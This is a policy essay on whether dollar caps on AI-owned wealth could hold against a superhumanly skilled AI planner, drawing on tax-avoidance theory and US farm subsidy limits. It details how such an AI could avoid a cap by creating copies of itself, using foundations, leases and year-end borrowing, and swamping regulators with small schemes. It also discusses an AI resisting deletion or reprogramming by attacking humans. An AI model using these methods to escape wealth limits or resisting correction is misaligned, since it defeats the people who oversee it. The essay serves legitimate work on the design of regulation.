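# Can fixed legal caps on AI wealth hold against an AI with superhuman skill at legal structuring?

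## What a cap on AI wealth would say and how a planner could get around it

A cap on AI wealth would be a legal limit on how much property an AI system may own. AI systems own nothing today because they are things in law, and whatever they earn belongs to the people or companies that run them. Some scholars want to let AI systems own property. If they succeed, lawmakers will have to decide how much, and a dollar limit is the simplest rule to write. But people have long found ways around dollar limits in tax and company law, and an AI may be much better at this than people are.

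### The case for AI property, and the worry about it

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the best-developed argument for AI property rights. Because they are concerned about human survival, they would let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who wrongs them. They consider a system about as capable as a person, with goals that don't quite match its owner's. Current law lets the owner delete or reprogram the system at any time, so the system has reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have reason to act first.

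Salib and Goldstein model this standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. In their example, mutual attack leaves each side with 1,000 points and mutual peace leaves each with 3,000, but a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Enforceable contracts make peace more valuable by letting the two sides trade repeatedly. Each trade is worth only 3 points to each side, but after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the figures are schematic. The AI also needs property rights, because a contract is worthless to it if anybody may take the proceeds. Salib summarized the argument in the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), saying that how AIs treat people will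 depend to a significant extent on how people treat them.

An AI that can keep its earnings can get rich. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously because a wealthy AI could buy weapons, political influence, or computing power to make itself smarter. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues against blanket bans on AI legal status but accepts that a capable AI might use property rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, though a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal status. Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) would refuse the rights outright, calling personhood for frontier AI systems "both unjustified and disastrous".

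### What limits people have proposed

Salib and Goldstein would tie the rights to duties. An AI could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or put money into weapons or political influence. It might have to report to regulators, log what it uses its computing power for, and hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They don't list a cap on wealth, and one would fit their argument poorly. In their model, the AI keeps the peace because of the total it expects to gain from trade over time. If a cap held that total below 5,000, attacking would become the better option again. A cap on what an AI may own at any one time would weaken the incentive for peace less than a cap on what it may ever earn, because the AI could keep spending and trading, but it would still weaken the incentive their proposal depends on.

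*AI Legal Personhood*, posted to the philosophy repository PhilArchive in September 2025 by Lopez of the AI Rights Institute, proposes a new legal status with financial limits, the Digital Entity, for AI systems that pass months of behavioural assessment. A newly recognised entity might face a cap on the value of its transactions. It could own only what its operations need, such as servers or an office, and could not make speculative investments or earn passive income until it had shown itself responsible. For richer entities, Lopez suggests progressive taxes, confiscatory at the extreme, and "wealth caps tied to active operations". Lopez's reason is that human fortunes change hands when their owners die, while an AI could go on accumulating wealth indefinitely. The proposal gives no dollar figures for these limits.

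To keep a restricted AI from creating an unrestricted one, Lopez would also have second-generation systems inherit the limits of the system that made them. The AI could still create ten equally restricted systems, each with its own allowance.

No jurisdiction appears to let an AI own property in its own name yet. According to AI Frontiers, AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. The closest thing to an exception is a plan in Delaware. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose daily business an AI agent would run. Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The company, not the AI, would own the property. It would have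 a single human or corporate member and operate within a supervised trial that ends after 30 months.

A reporter's remark in *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) says that no one had offered AI agents a legal identity of their own before the Delaware plan, but the article did not survey the world's property law. The plan is not law, and Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expected legislators to introduce the bill in 2027. The draft text, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires proof that the AIC will have adequate capital, which sets a minimum on its assets rather than a maximum. The committee in charge could attach "conditions or limitations" to an approval, so a cap is at least possible.

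There is no record of an AI testing a cap on its own wealth, so the evidence has to come by analogy from caps on people and companies and from how their advisers responded to those caps.

### The $10 million clause

Suppose a legislature gives AI systems property rights and adds one sentence:

> No AI system may own assets worth more than $10 million.

Lawyers call this a bright-line rule. Lawmakers fix the test in advance and leave little to judgement, as with a speed limit. The alternative is a standard, such as a ban on holding "an unreasonable amount of wealth", which a judge or official applies to the facts afterwards. A bright line is attractive because everyone knows where it is, but that includes the planner, the human adviser or AI that designs the AI's affairs. A leak is value or activity that escapes a cap without breaching its words, and this clause allows several.

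A cap has to define who counts as one holder. "AI system" might mean a set of weights, one running copy of them, or one copy together with its memory and bank account. Under the last definition, an AI that expects its business to earn $50 million can start four more copies of itself, register each one, and divide the customers among the five. Each copy ends up with $10 million without breaking the rule, but the five have the same goals and together control $50 million.

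In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can split activity among many of them, and a minimum-capital requirement for each entity loses its force. A maximum for each entity would lose its force for much the same reason. Lopez is more hopeful and thinks that copying limits itself, because a copy may drift towards goals of its own, compete with its maker, and have to build a reputation from nothing. That may be right about copies that operate independently. But a planner could instead use an ownerless foundation managed by the AI, which would hold the money just as well and has no goals of its own that could drift.

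The usual fix is an aggregation rule, which counts connected persons or entities as one holder. With AI, it is hard to decide what should count as a connection. If shared weights are enough, every copy of a popular model shares a single $10 million allowance, including copies that work for rival firms and have never communicated. If the test is whether the copies act together, somebody has to judge that after the fact, which turns the bright line into a standard. Small differences in how the law defines "entity" also matter a lot. Delaware's draft bill includes a series in its definition, meaning a compartment within a company whose assets the law shields from the creditors of the company or its other compartments. A per-entity cap that used this definition would give one company another $10 million allowance for every compartment.

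The cap must also define what counts as an asset and how to value it. An AI that already has $10 million wants a data centre worth $40 million. It finds an investor to buy the data centre and leases it for twenty years at the market rent. The AI can now use the data centre but owns only the lease, which has almost no resale value because a buyer would have to keep paying full rent. The drafter could count leased property as if the AI owned it, but then an AI that rents an hour of computing time would be treated as owning part of a data centre for that hour, and someone would have to value that part.

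Debt causes a similar problem. The clause counts assets and ignores debts, so an AI with a $12 million warehouse and an $11 million mortgage would be in breach with a net worth of only $1 million. If the clause counted net worth instead, an AI with $10 million of its own could borrow another $190 million and control $200 million of property without exceeding the cap. Many things an AI might own, such as its own software or shares in a private company, also have no market price.

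The drafter must also decide when to count the AI's wealth. Read literally, the clause applies at every moment, but no regulator can value a whole estate continuously, and a jump in share prices could put an honest holder in breach overnight. Suppose the drafter chooses a yearly count on 31 December instead. An AI trades all year with $10 million of its own and $20 million of borrowed money. On 30 December it sells enough to repay the loan, on the 31st it owns exactly $10 million, and on 2 January it borrows the $20 million again. A grace period has a similar weakness, because an AI with 90 days to get back under the cap can spend 89 days over it and one day under, then start again.

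A competent accountant would quickly think of all three arrangements, and a competent drafter could block each of them by name.

### Avoidance, evasion and backup rules

The copies, the lease and the year-end repayment are all forms of avoidance, in which the planner openly arranges the AI's affairs to meet the words of the rule while defeating its purpose. Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding it, for instance by keeping another $5 million in an account under a false name. A regulator mostly needs information to combat evasion, and the logs and disclosures that Salib and Goldstein suggest would help. Information isn't enough to combat avoidance, because the regulator can inspect all five copies and their full accounts and find no breach to punish.

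Some tax systems therefore back up their bright-line rules with a standard. A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, lets an authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that obeys the words of the law but abuses it. With a GAAR behind the $10 million clause, an official could treat the five copies as one holder with $50 million, although the clause itself doesn't require this. The decision may depend on a purpose test, in which the official asks why somebody made the arrangement, for example whether avoidance was a main purpose. An AI could defend its copies more easily if it started them to serve customers in five countries than if it started them in the week its balance reached $9.9 million. Officials may also look for economic substance, a real change in economic position apart from the legal or tax benefit. The year-end repayment would probably fail that test, since the AI is back where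 it began within three days.

Tests like these lack some of the certainty that made the dollar figure attractive. The loss matters most to a compliant AI holder, meaning an AI system that owns property and intends to respect both the words and the purpose of the cap. It also matters for safety if, as Salib and Goldstein think, secure property gives an AI reason to cooperate.

### What "superhuman skill at legal structuring" covers

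Human legal planning is expensive, which protects many badly drafted rules, because nobody pays lawyers $2 million to save $500,000. Legal fees are one kind of friction, which means any cost or risk, other than legal penalties, that makes an arrangement less attractive. An AI that can search every statute, ruling and treaty for a few dollars removes much of the legal bill, but not the risk that the investor who owns the data centre goes bankrupt or that the lender refuses to lend again in January.

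Being able to search with little effort matters more when provisions interact. Two hundred provisions that might affect a holder's affairs form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three. A human adviser looks at the few that experience suggests, but a machine could check them all, including combinations of rules that different legislatures wrote decades apart without considering each other's work.

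The skill also covers predicting what courts and officials will do, and running many arrangements at once. If each arrangement has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving a legal challenge, and the outcomes are independent, a planner who tries ten has about a 97 per cent chance that at least one survives. Often the outcomes won't be independent, because a single judgment can invalidate every arrangement built on the same idea, so a good planner would vary the ideas. Researchers have begun to test how well current AI systems can find loopholes.

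The definition excludes lying, concealment, forgery, bribery and hacking. An AI willing to do those things would be dangerous under any rule, so we would learn little about caps from its success. The AI considered here files accurate accounts, answers the regulator's questions and obeys court orders, and it may still end up controlling $50 million.

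## The theoretical case that every rule leaks, and its limits

English kings spent more than 250 years trying to control who could hold land, and landowners' lawyers kept finding ways around the rules. The Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand") of 1279 banned transfers of land to religious houses. Feudal lords, above all the king, collected payments when a tenant died and an heir took over. A monastery never died, so a lord whose land passed to one lost those payments for good. Lopez wants to cap AI wealth for nearly the same reason.

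Religious houses tried to get around the 1279 ban on their acquiring land by staging lawsuits. A monastery would sue a friendly landowner, claiming that it had always owned the land. The landowner would put up no defence, and the court would award the land to the monastery without any transfer in law. A statute of 1285 made juries check such claims. Landowners also gave land to friends to hold "to the use of" a monastery, which received the income without owning the land. Parliament did not extend the ban to this arrangement until 1391.

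Other landowners had adopted the use, in which a man gave his land to several friends, who held it for his benefit while he lived and afterwards for whomever he had named. The friends were the legal owners and replaced any who died, so no heir inherited and no payment fell due. Henry VIII's Statute of Uses of 1536 targeted this split between title and benefit by making whoever had the benefit the legal owner. But it didn't apply to land held on a lease, and judges decided that it didn't apply when the friends had real duties, such as collecting rents. Lawyers also stacked one use on another, giving land to Ann for the use of Ben for the use of Clara. The statute made Ben the owner and had no further effect. In 1557 judges ruled that Clara got nothing, but in the next century the Court of Chancery began to protect interests like hers, which became the modern trust. An AI that put money in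 a foundation it managed would be doing much the same as these landowners.

This history shows that planners can keep up with lawmakers for centuries, but not that every rule must leak, because people rarely write about the rules that worked. There are several theories for that stronger claim, but they prove less than people sometimes think.

### Deciding before or after

Lawmakers choose between rules and standards partly on cost. Kaplow (1992) observed in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for judges to apply. So the choice depends heavily on how often the legal question will come up.

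Suppose a regulator has to decide which leases count as ownership under the $10 million clause. A detailed rule costs $5 million to write, and each holder then spends $1,000 applying it. A standard, such as "a lease that amounts to ownership", costs $500,000 to write, but each holder spends $10,000 on advice. (These costs are invented.) The rule costs $4.5 million more to write but saves each holder $9,000, so it pays for itself once 500 holders have used it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which also favours rules.

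Kaplow separates the question of timing from that of detail. A rule is crude only if its drafters keep it simple, and they could instead write one that sorts leases into 400 kinds. Human holders would hate such a rule, but an AI could read it in seconds, so the case for very detailed rules is stronger when the holders are AI systems. However, 400 categories also create many boundaries, and each one gives a planner a possible way around the rule.

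### Loopholes as voting tricks

The legal philosopher Leo Katz argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes would exist even if drafters were perfect, for the same reason that clever people can manipulate votes. He thinks the usual explanation is mostly wrong. It holds that a rule's words never quite match its purpose, so the rule misses some things it should catch, and lawyers exploit the misses. Katz argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with this mismatch.

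Philosophical Disquisitions' *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018) retells one of Katz's examples. A law school proposes to fine professors €100 for every day they are late with exam marks. The faculty splits into three equal groups:

- Radicals want €1,000 a day but would settle for €100.
- Moderates want €100, and would rather have no fine than €1,000.
- Conservatives want no fine, but think that if there must be one it should be at least €1,000.

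In a straight vote, the €100 fine would beat no fine by two to one. But the worst offender gets the faculty to vote first on raising the fine to €1,000. Radicals and conservatives pass the amendment, then moderates and conservatives reject the amended fine. He pays nothing, without having broken a rule or changed anyone's mind. Legislators call this a killer amendment, and *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, Katz's blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes loopholes as its exact analogue.

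The analogy treats the aims of a law as voters. The law of self-defence, for instance, has to respect a person's right to fight back and also discourage needless killing, and these aims rank the possible actions differently. Somebody who can change which actions are available can change which aim wins. A man who wants to kill an enemy can pick a fight in a place with no way out, because the law would otherwise expect him to retreat.

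*Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) models the idea mathematically. It treats a legal system as a function that takes a person's options and returns the legal ones. A planner can manipulate the system by removing an option (contraction) or adding one (expansion) so that a forbidden option becomes legal. The paper shows that a legal system can prevent both only if it applies a single ranking of all possible options and always requires the best one available, with a free choice between ties.

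No sensible legal system can rank every option on a single master list. Suppose robbers order a man to help them rob a bank. If they threaten him with severe pain, the law of duress lets him help. If they only threaten to destroy his manuscript, he must refuse. And if he has to choose between the pain and the loss of the manuscript, which affect only him, the law leaves it to him. Since the law allows either choice in the first and third cases, a master list would have to rank pain equal to helping the robbers and equal to losing the manuscript. Helping the robbers would then rank equal to losing the manuscript, but the law forbids helping them to save it. The contradiction arises because the law takes account of how much a person stands to lose, which most people want it to do.

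A wealth cap can have the same weakness once it includes an exception. Suppose the legislature adds a hardship clause to the $10 million cap. An AI over the limit must sell the excess, but it may keep the excess if no buyer exists, because forcing it to give property away seems too harsh. An AI with $30 million of assets that it can sell or give away may not keep the extra $20 million. But it can use manipulation by contraction, buying assets under contracts that forbid resale. It can then no longer sell the assets, so the clause lets it keep them, even though it could still legally give them away.

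The legislature could respond that an AI may not rely on hardship it created by removing the option to sell. The AI would then look for assets that never had a buyer. The legislature could next ask why the AI bought those assets, and the AI could prepare even earlier. Katz and Sandroni prove that this sequence ends only with what they call a strict law, under which each option is always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives were and however the situation arose. A strict cap would take property even from an AI that had bought ordinary shares and could not sell them because a market crash left no buyers.

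But the $10 million clause in its original, one-sentence form is very nearly a strict law already, since owning $10,000,001 is illegal whatever the reason. The theorem implies that nobody can evade such a law, yet the twenty-year lease gets around it easily. Both can be true because the theorem concerns turning a forbidden option into a legal one, while an AI that leases a data centre takes a different option that was always legal and is nearly as good. This is the usual kind of leak, a mismatch between a rule's words and its purpose. Katz and Sandroni claim less for their theory than Katz did in 2010, and offer it as a complement to the usual one.

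A cap without exceptions is harsh, and planners can still avoid it by using close substitutes for what it covers. If drafters add exceptions to make the cap fair, planners can manipulate those too.

Katz and Sandroni also conclude that if the law has no master ranking of outcomes, its overall purpose is hard to identify, and so it is hard to say that an arrangement defeats that purpose. This matters for general anti-avoidance rules. Katz concludes in the post on killer amendments that lawyers needn't feel bad about exploiting loopholes. This doesn't seem to follow for a wealth cap, which has one dominant aim, to limit how much one AI controls, whereas self-defence law balances conflicting aims. Five copies with $50 million between them plainly defeat the cap's aim. The purpose is harder to identify where the cap meets its exceptions.

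The theorems also prove only that some manipulation is possible, not how much it is worth. It might be worth fifty dollars or a billion dollars.

### Perfect markets and rare transactions

The economist Joseph Stiglitz reached an even broader result in *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* (1985). If capital markets were perfect, so that anyone could borrow, lend and trade any amount without cost, an astute taxpayer could avoid all income tax without spending less or taking on more risk.

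One method is to postpone the tax. An investor makes two opposite bets on the price of copper, so that whichever way the price moves, one bet loses $500,000 and the other gains the same amount. In December the investor closes the losing bet and deducts the loss from other income. In January the investor closes the winning bet, so the tax on the gain is due a year later. Another pair of bets can postpone the tax again. The investor takes almost no risk, and in a perfect market could do this on any scale at no cost. Other methods shift income to people who pay lower rates, or turn it into a kind of income that the law taxes less.

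Stiglitz took the fact that governments do collect income tax as evidence that real markets are imperfect or that real taxpayers are not very astute. If the taxpayer were a superhuman planner, only the first explanation would remain. It is less clear how far Stiglitz's result applies to a cap on wealth. In a perfect market an AI could rent anything it was not allowed to own, so a cap on ownership would do little to limit what it could use. But an AI that earns $50 million and may keep only $10 million also needs another holder it trusts for the remaining $40 million, and renting doesn't solve that problem.

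On Kaplow's reasoning, drafters should write rules for common transactions and skip rare ones, since a rule that nobody uses is wasted effort. David Weisbach, a tax scholar, pointed out in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that this fails when people are looking for mistakes in the rules. If the rules treat an odd transaction too generously, taxpayers will start doing it, and it will soon become common. Drafters who rely on rules alone therefore have to cover every odd transaction in advance, which makes the law enormously complicated. A background standard against abuse lets them leave out the odd cases and keep the rules simple.

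This argument is stronger when searching for loopholes takes little effort, because a drafter without a background standard would have to cover every odd combination of provisions that an AI planner might find. The drafter could use an AI too, but in simulations patches have tended to produce new loopholes.

Weisbach's division of labour assumes that the rules are fairly certain and that the uncertainty comes from the standard. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan questioned this in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), a study of how businesses comply creatively with the letter of tax and accounting rules. Someone still has to interpret the terms of a precise rule, and people with money at stake will fight over them, so its meaning, much like a standard's, may be settled only after the event. Temple Law School's *Tax is Not All Rules* similarly argues that many tax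 provisions that sound like rules are really standards.

The word "own" in the $10 million clause is an example. If the AI's lease lets it buy the data centre for $1 at the end of twenty years, a judge might well decide that it owned the building from the start. So the planner can't be sure that the clause's number will decide the case. This uncertainty gives a bright-line rule some of the deterrent effect of a standard, but also some of its drawbacks, since a compliant AI holder can't be sure either. In Craswell and Calfee's model of uncertain standards, discussed later, such doubt can make people hold back too much or too little.

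### A gap that nobody uses

The theories above mostly support the claim that gaps exist, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on a cap needs to know whether those gaps are worth using. The best evidence on that comes from two American tax rules that David Schizer compared in *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001).

Section 1259 of the US tax code is aimed at investors who want to lock in a gain on their shares without selling them and paying tax. They could do this by using a derivative (a contract whose value depends on the price of something else) to cancel out any further rise or fall in the shares. Section 1259 treats this as a sale. Section 1260 is aimed at investors who try to pay less tax on a hedge fund's returns by holding a derivative that tracks the fund instead of a stake in it.

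Congress used the same wording in both sections, and in theory the same trick defeats both. The investor changes the contract slightly, so that it no longer matches the gains and losses closely enough to trigger the rule. Schizer found that investors commonly did this under section 1259 but rarely under section 1260. The difference was whether securities dealers could protect themselves when they took the other side of the contract. A dealer who sells a modified contract on a listed share can do so by trading the share as its price moves. That doesn't work for stakes in a hedge fund, which investors can usually buy and sell only at set times, so dealers couldn't supply the contract.

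This is strong evidence that the words of a rule don't determine how much it leaks, but weaker evidence that friction reliably protects a rule's purpose. A year later, Schizer's *Frictions and tax-advantaged hedge fund returns* (2002) reported that investors, blocked by friction from one route, were seeking the same tax advantage through insurance and offshore corporations. *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* (Brennan and Schizer, 2024), which returned to section 1260, concluded that rules written to plug particular loopholes often fail and sometimes make matters worse.

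Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) added professional, ethical and political constraints to the ordinary transaction costs that hold planners back. A law firm may refuse to approve an arrangement for fear of damaging its reputation, and a large company may drop one to avoid bad press. These constraints work on people who have careers and social standing to protect. An AI planner might have stronger scruples than a human lawyer or none at all, depending on how its developers trained it. It also might not need a law firm's approval unless the legislature required it.

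### The planner's condition

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. A planner who cares only about money will use an arrangement if:

> benefit > search cost + friction + (probability of challenge × sanction)

Here "challenge" means a successful one, and "sanction" means everything the planner then loses, including the benefit itself if the authority takes it back.

In this example, whose numbers are again invented, an arrangement would bring in $1 million. Human lawyers charge $600,000 to find and check it. Friction costs another $300,000, mainly what a partner charges for taking part. A challenge has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, in which case the planner would have to return the $1 million and pay a $500,000 penalty. The last column shows the case where an AI can do the legal work for $2,000.

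| | Human advisers | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost | $600,000 | $2,000 |
| Friction | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected sanction (20% of $1.5 million) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total cost | $1,200,000 | $602,000 |
| Benefit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Worth using? | No | Yes, by $398,000 |

Legal fees protect the rule when human advisers design the arrangement, but another deterrent would have to increase to protect it from the AI. The arrangement would stop being worthwhile if friction rose above $698,000, the chance of a successful challenge rose above about 47 per cent, or the sanction rose above $3.49 million.

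Easier search also changes the other terms. A human client might see three possible arrangements and give up if all of them carry heavy friction. An AI can look at thousands and pick the one with the least friction. It can also use arrangements too small to interest a human, such as one that gains $10,000 but would have cost more than that in legal fees. If it runs 1,000 of those and the regulator has staff to challenge 50 a year, each has at most a 5 per cent chance of being challenged in a given year. A regulator with its own AI could challenge more, but only as fast as courts could hear the cases.

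Some friction would remain. An AI can't persuade an unwilling dealer to sell a contract by reading more law, or build a data centre faster by restructuring the company that owns it. Friction that comes from distrust is easier to remove. The medieval landowner had to trust his friends not to take his land, a real danger before the Chancellor's court began to enforce uses. An AI whose money is held by its own copies may face much less of this risk, unless Lopez is right that copies drift apart.

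If search and friction both fell to zero, only the expected sanction would hold the planner back. Under a bright-line rule whose words clearly permit the arrangement, the expected sanction is also zero, so the rule leaks without limit. Adding a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) that only cancels the benefit is not enough, because a planner who risks losing only the $1 million it gained will try anything with some chance of success. To deter it, the law needs a penalty on top of cancelling the benefit. That penalty must be at least four times the benefit if the chance of a successful challenge is 20 per cent, and at least nineteen times if it is 5 per cent.

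The cap itself makes such penalties hard to collect. An AI that obeys the $10 million limit has at most $10 million to lose. If it gains another $40 million through four copies and the authority wins, the authority can take at most $50 million. With no other costs, the AI is deterred only if the authority's chance of winning is at least 40/50, or 80 per cent. The required chance rises with the number of extra copies, from 50 per cent with one to 99 per cent with 99.

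Besides taking an AI's money, a regulator could threaten to suspend its right to make contracts. The AI would then lose everything it expected to earn in future, which might be far more than it owned. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, those future earnings are the AI's reason for keeping the peace, so an AI that expected a regulator to suspend it by mistake would have less reason to do so.

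## American farm payment limits: one cap, many recipients

Since 1970 the United States has limited how much subsidy one person may collect in a year from its main crop programmes. Like the $10 million clause, it sets a dollar limit for each holder, although it limits what a farmer receives rather than owns. Large farms have mostly got around it by adding holders.

The first limit was $55,000 a year for each of three groups of crops: cotton, wheat and feed grains. Congress replaced it in 1973 with a combined limit of $20,000, and by the 1980s the figure was $50,000. Some large farms responded by dividing themselves among more recipients. A House of Representatives report on a 1987 reform, quoted in GAO's *Farm Program Payments* (2004), complained that a few producers had found legal ways round the limits and that passive investors were collecting money meant for farmers. (GAO is the Government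 Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

### How a partnership multiplies the limit

An example in GAO's *Farm Programs* (2020) comes from the years when the limit was $125,000. A farm of 12,500 acres earns subsidy at $80 an acre, so without a limit it would collect $1 million. What it actually collects depends on who runs it:

| Who runs the farm | Limits that apply | Most it can collect |
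|---|---|---|
| One unmarried farmer | 1 | $125,000 |
| A married couple in a general partnership | 2 | $250,000 |
| Four married couples in a general partnership | 8 | $1,000,000 |
| The same eight people through a corporation | 1 | $125,000 |

The partners must all qualify as farmers, but the land and the crops are the same in every row.

Whether the partnership defeats the cap depends on who ends up with the money. If eight people really share the farm equally, nobody gets more than $125,000 and the limit has worked. But suppose one founder set up the partnership, still owns the land, and charges the partners $80 an acre above the market rent. The whole $1 million then goes to the founder as rent.

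In 2004 GAO described two real operations much like this. In one, a family's partnerships farmed about 6,000 acres and received more than $800,000 in subsidies in 2001. They still made a small loss that year, while farms of that size averaged $298,000 in net income. The money had gone to other family companies, which sold the partnerships goods and services at high prices and bought their crops cheaply.

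The other operation farmed more than 50,000 acres through a partnership of over 30 corporations. It collected more than $5 million in farm payments and also made a loss. A related finance company had lent it $6 million at 10 per cent when similar loans cost 8 per cent. In one sale to related grain elevators, fees for drying, storage and grading cut the proceeds from about $1 million to about $500,000. The lender and the elevators all had ownership links to one person, who had set up the farming entities but had no direct stake in them. A regulator who looked only at the list of partners would not have found the main beneficiary.

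### Counting entities, then counting people

Congress made its first serious attempt to define a holder in the 1987 reform. Its three-entity rule let a person collect subsidies as an individual and through two entities, or through three entities but not as an individual. This stopped anyone from collecting through ten corporations, but planners also learned from it how many to use. In 2004, when the limit was $180,000, a farmer could collect that amount directly and another $90,000 from each of two corporations by owning half of each, so the farmer's real limit was $360,000.

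The reform saved little at first. GAO's *Agriculture Payments* found that it cut 1989 payments by $3.4 million, in a year when the programmes paid out billions. Congress had given farmers time to reorganise and avoid losing money, and 12 of 52 operations that the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed had done so.

In 2008 Congress replaced the three-entity rule with direct attribution (Schnepf and Stubbs 2020, *U.S. Farm Programs*). USDA now traces each payment through up to four layers of ownership to a human being and adds up everything that person receives. Suppose a farmer with a $125,000 limit receives $100,000 in payments for her own farm and owns half of a corporation that would otherwise receive $100,000. Her share of the corporation's payment would be $50,000, but she has only $25,000 left under her limit, so USDA pays the corporation $75,000.

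Direct attribution is an aggregation rule that stopped one person from collecting more by owning more entities. It works because the chain of ownership ends with a person who has one Social Security number and can't easily get another. An AI has no obvious equivalent. If each copy of an AI counts as a person, tracing the ownership of five companies to five copies still leaves five separate caps.

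Even with human recipients, direct attribution did not reduce payments to the eight-member partnership, because its members were different people. To limit those payments, USDA had to decide which members were really farmers.

### Who counts as a farmer

The 1987 reform requires every recipient to be "actively engaged in farming". A recipient must contribute land, capital or equipment, and also labour or management. USDA set the labour requirement at 1,000 hours a year or half the hours that a farm the size of the recipient's share would need, whichever is less. Its draft regulations of 1988 set the same test for management. Some commenters objected that the quality of a manager's decisions mattered more than the time spent, and USDA dropped the hours test for management. The final regulations instead required the management contribution to be "critical to the profitability of the farming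 operation".

That turned a bright-line rule into a standard, and nearly everyone chose to qualify under it. GAO surveyed USDA's field offices about the partnerships and joint ventures they had reviewed for 2001. Of the 992 recipients in these operations, 985 claimed to have contributed management, alone or together with labour, and the other seven relied on labour alone.

GAO's auditors also read 86 review files and found 26 in which some recipients seemed to have little to do with the farm. The files came mostly from places with many large cotton and rice farms, so the proportion doesn't apply to American farms generally. In one case, 11 partners collected about $1 million for a farm in a state where none of them lived. They held five management meetings that year, three in another state, and some partners joined by telephone. USDA accepted all 11 as active managers. If it had rejected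 any, the farm would have lost about $90,000 for each one.

Nine years later, GAO's *Farm Programs* (2013) found that the test had hardly changed. A recipient could pass it by providing any one of eight kinds of service, including marketing the crop or helping to prepare financial reports, and didn't have to visit the farm. One partner could handle crop insurance, another seed and a third relations with landlords, and each could claim a separate payment limit. In the states whose records were complete enough to use, USDA's reviewers accepted 684 of 688 management claims for 2009. For 2015 they accepted 1,067 of 1,102, according to GAO's 2020 report.

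The way USDA checked claims makes it hard to believe that acceptance rates of 97 per cent or more mean almost everyone was telling the truth. Of 27 review files that GAO examined for the 2020 report, only six recorded an interview with any of the farm's members. Officials in one state thought the evidence for six members was inadequate but didn't interview them, because they expected to lose on appeal. Another official said that the paperwork prepared by consulting firms for large farms was always good enough to pass. About 27,000 partnerships and joint ventures received payments for 2015. After waivers, USDA assigned only 256 reviews for that year, though it concentrated on farms that had received large payments or had recently reorganised.

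The officials had reason to fear appeals. In a case from GAO's 2013 report, an elderly couple, their three children and the children's spouses all claimed to manage a farm of about 10,000 acres. Only the parents lived nearby, and the farm employed three managers. USDA's reviewers rejected all eight claims, and a state committee agreed. An appeals officer overturned the decision, partly because the full-time manager earned only 42 per cent of what an outside firm would have charged for the work. The officer concluded that the family must have done the rest of the managing. USDA objected that nothing in the regulations supported this comparison, but it lost again.

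The dollar limit was clear, but farms got around it through the standard for deciding who counted as a recipient. A standard protects a cap only if officials can get the facts, have time to review them and win the appeals.

### The "scheme or device" clause

The 1987 reform also contained a small anti-avoidance rule. A person who adopts a "scheme or device" to evade the limits loses all payments for that year and the next. On paper, the rule was well suited to partnerships that passed their subsidies to a founder's other companies. USDA's regulations extended it to schemes that have "the effect of evading" the limits, which suggests that officials needn't prove a bad motive.

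Officials seem to have rarely used the clause, though there appears to be no published count. Some who spoke to GAO for the 2004 report believed they had to prove fraudulent intent, which would have limited the clause to cases close to evasion. GAO thought the law was unclear on whether fraud was required and asked USDA to clarify, but USDA declined. USDA's handbook gave no examples beyond those in the regulations. Officials also said that such cases took a lot of staff time and that losing one discouraged other offices from trying. In four of the states with the most large farms, officials believed that some operations existed mainly to get round the limits, but USDA didn't think its regulations gave it enough basis to act. GAO referred the two operations described above to USDA's inspector general.

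The penalty is also weaker than it sounds. The founder who recovers the whole $1 million each year through rent would get $2 million over two years, or nothing if USDA applies the clause in the first year. Staying within the limit would bring in $250,000 over the same period. Ignoring other costs, the partnership pays more on average unless the chance that USDA applies the clause in the first year is above 87.5 per cent.

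### A limit that Congress kept loosening

By 2013 both chambers of Congress had approved bills under which only one person per farm could qualify through management alone. The law passed in 2014 was milder. It required USDA to write a stricter definition of management and to consider limiting the number of managers, but it exempted farms whose members all belonged to one family. USDA's 2015 regulations required managers of other farms to work at least 500 hours a year or do a quarter of the farm's management, and limited each of these farms to three qualifying managers.

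GAO's *Farm Programs* (2018) reports that the 50 operations that received the most for 2015 averaged $884,495, about seven times the individual limit. The biggest, a partnership with 34 members, nearly all of them corporations, received $3.7 million. Twenty-five people claimed to manage it, and ten of their spouses qualified for payments through them.

Under the new regulations this partnership could have collected at most $750,000, for three managers and their spouses. Instead, it split into three for 2016. GAO found that one of the new partnerships had eight members from a single family, so the limit on managers didn't apply. The other two had 19 members between them, and all 19 qualified through labour, which has no limit on numbers. Together the three could collect up to $3,375,000. In 2015 nobody in the original partnership had claimed to do farm labour. GAO's figures don't show whether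 the members of the two non-family partnerships really did start working in the fields or whether their advisers described the same work differently.

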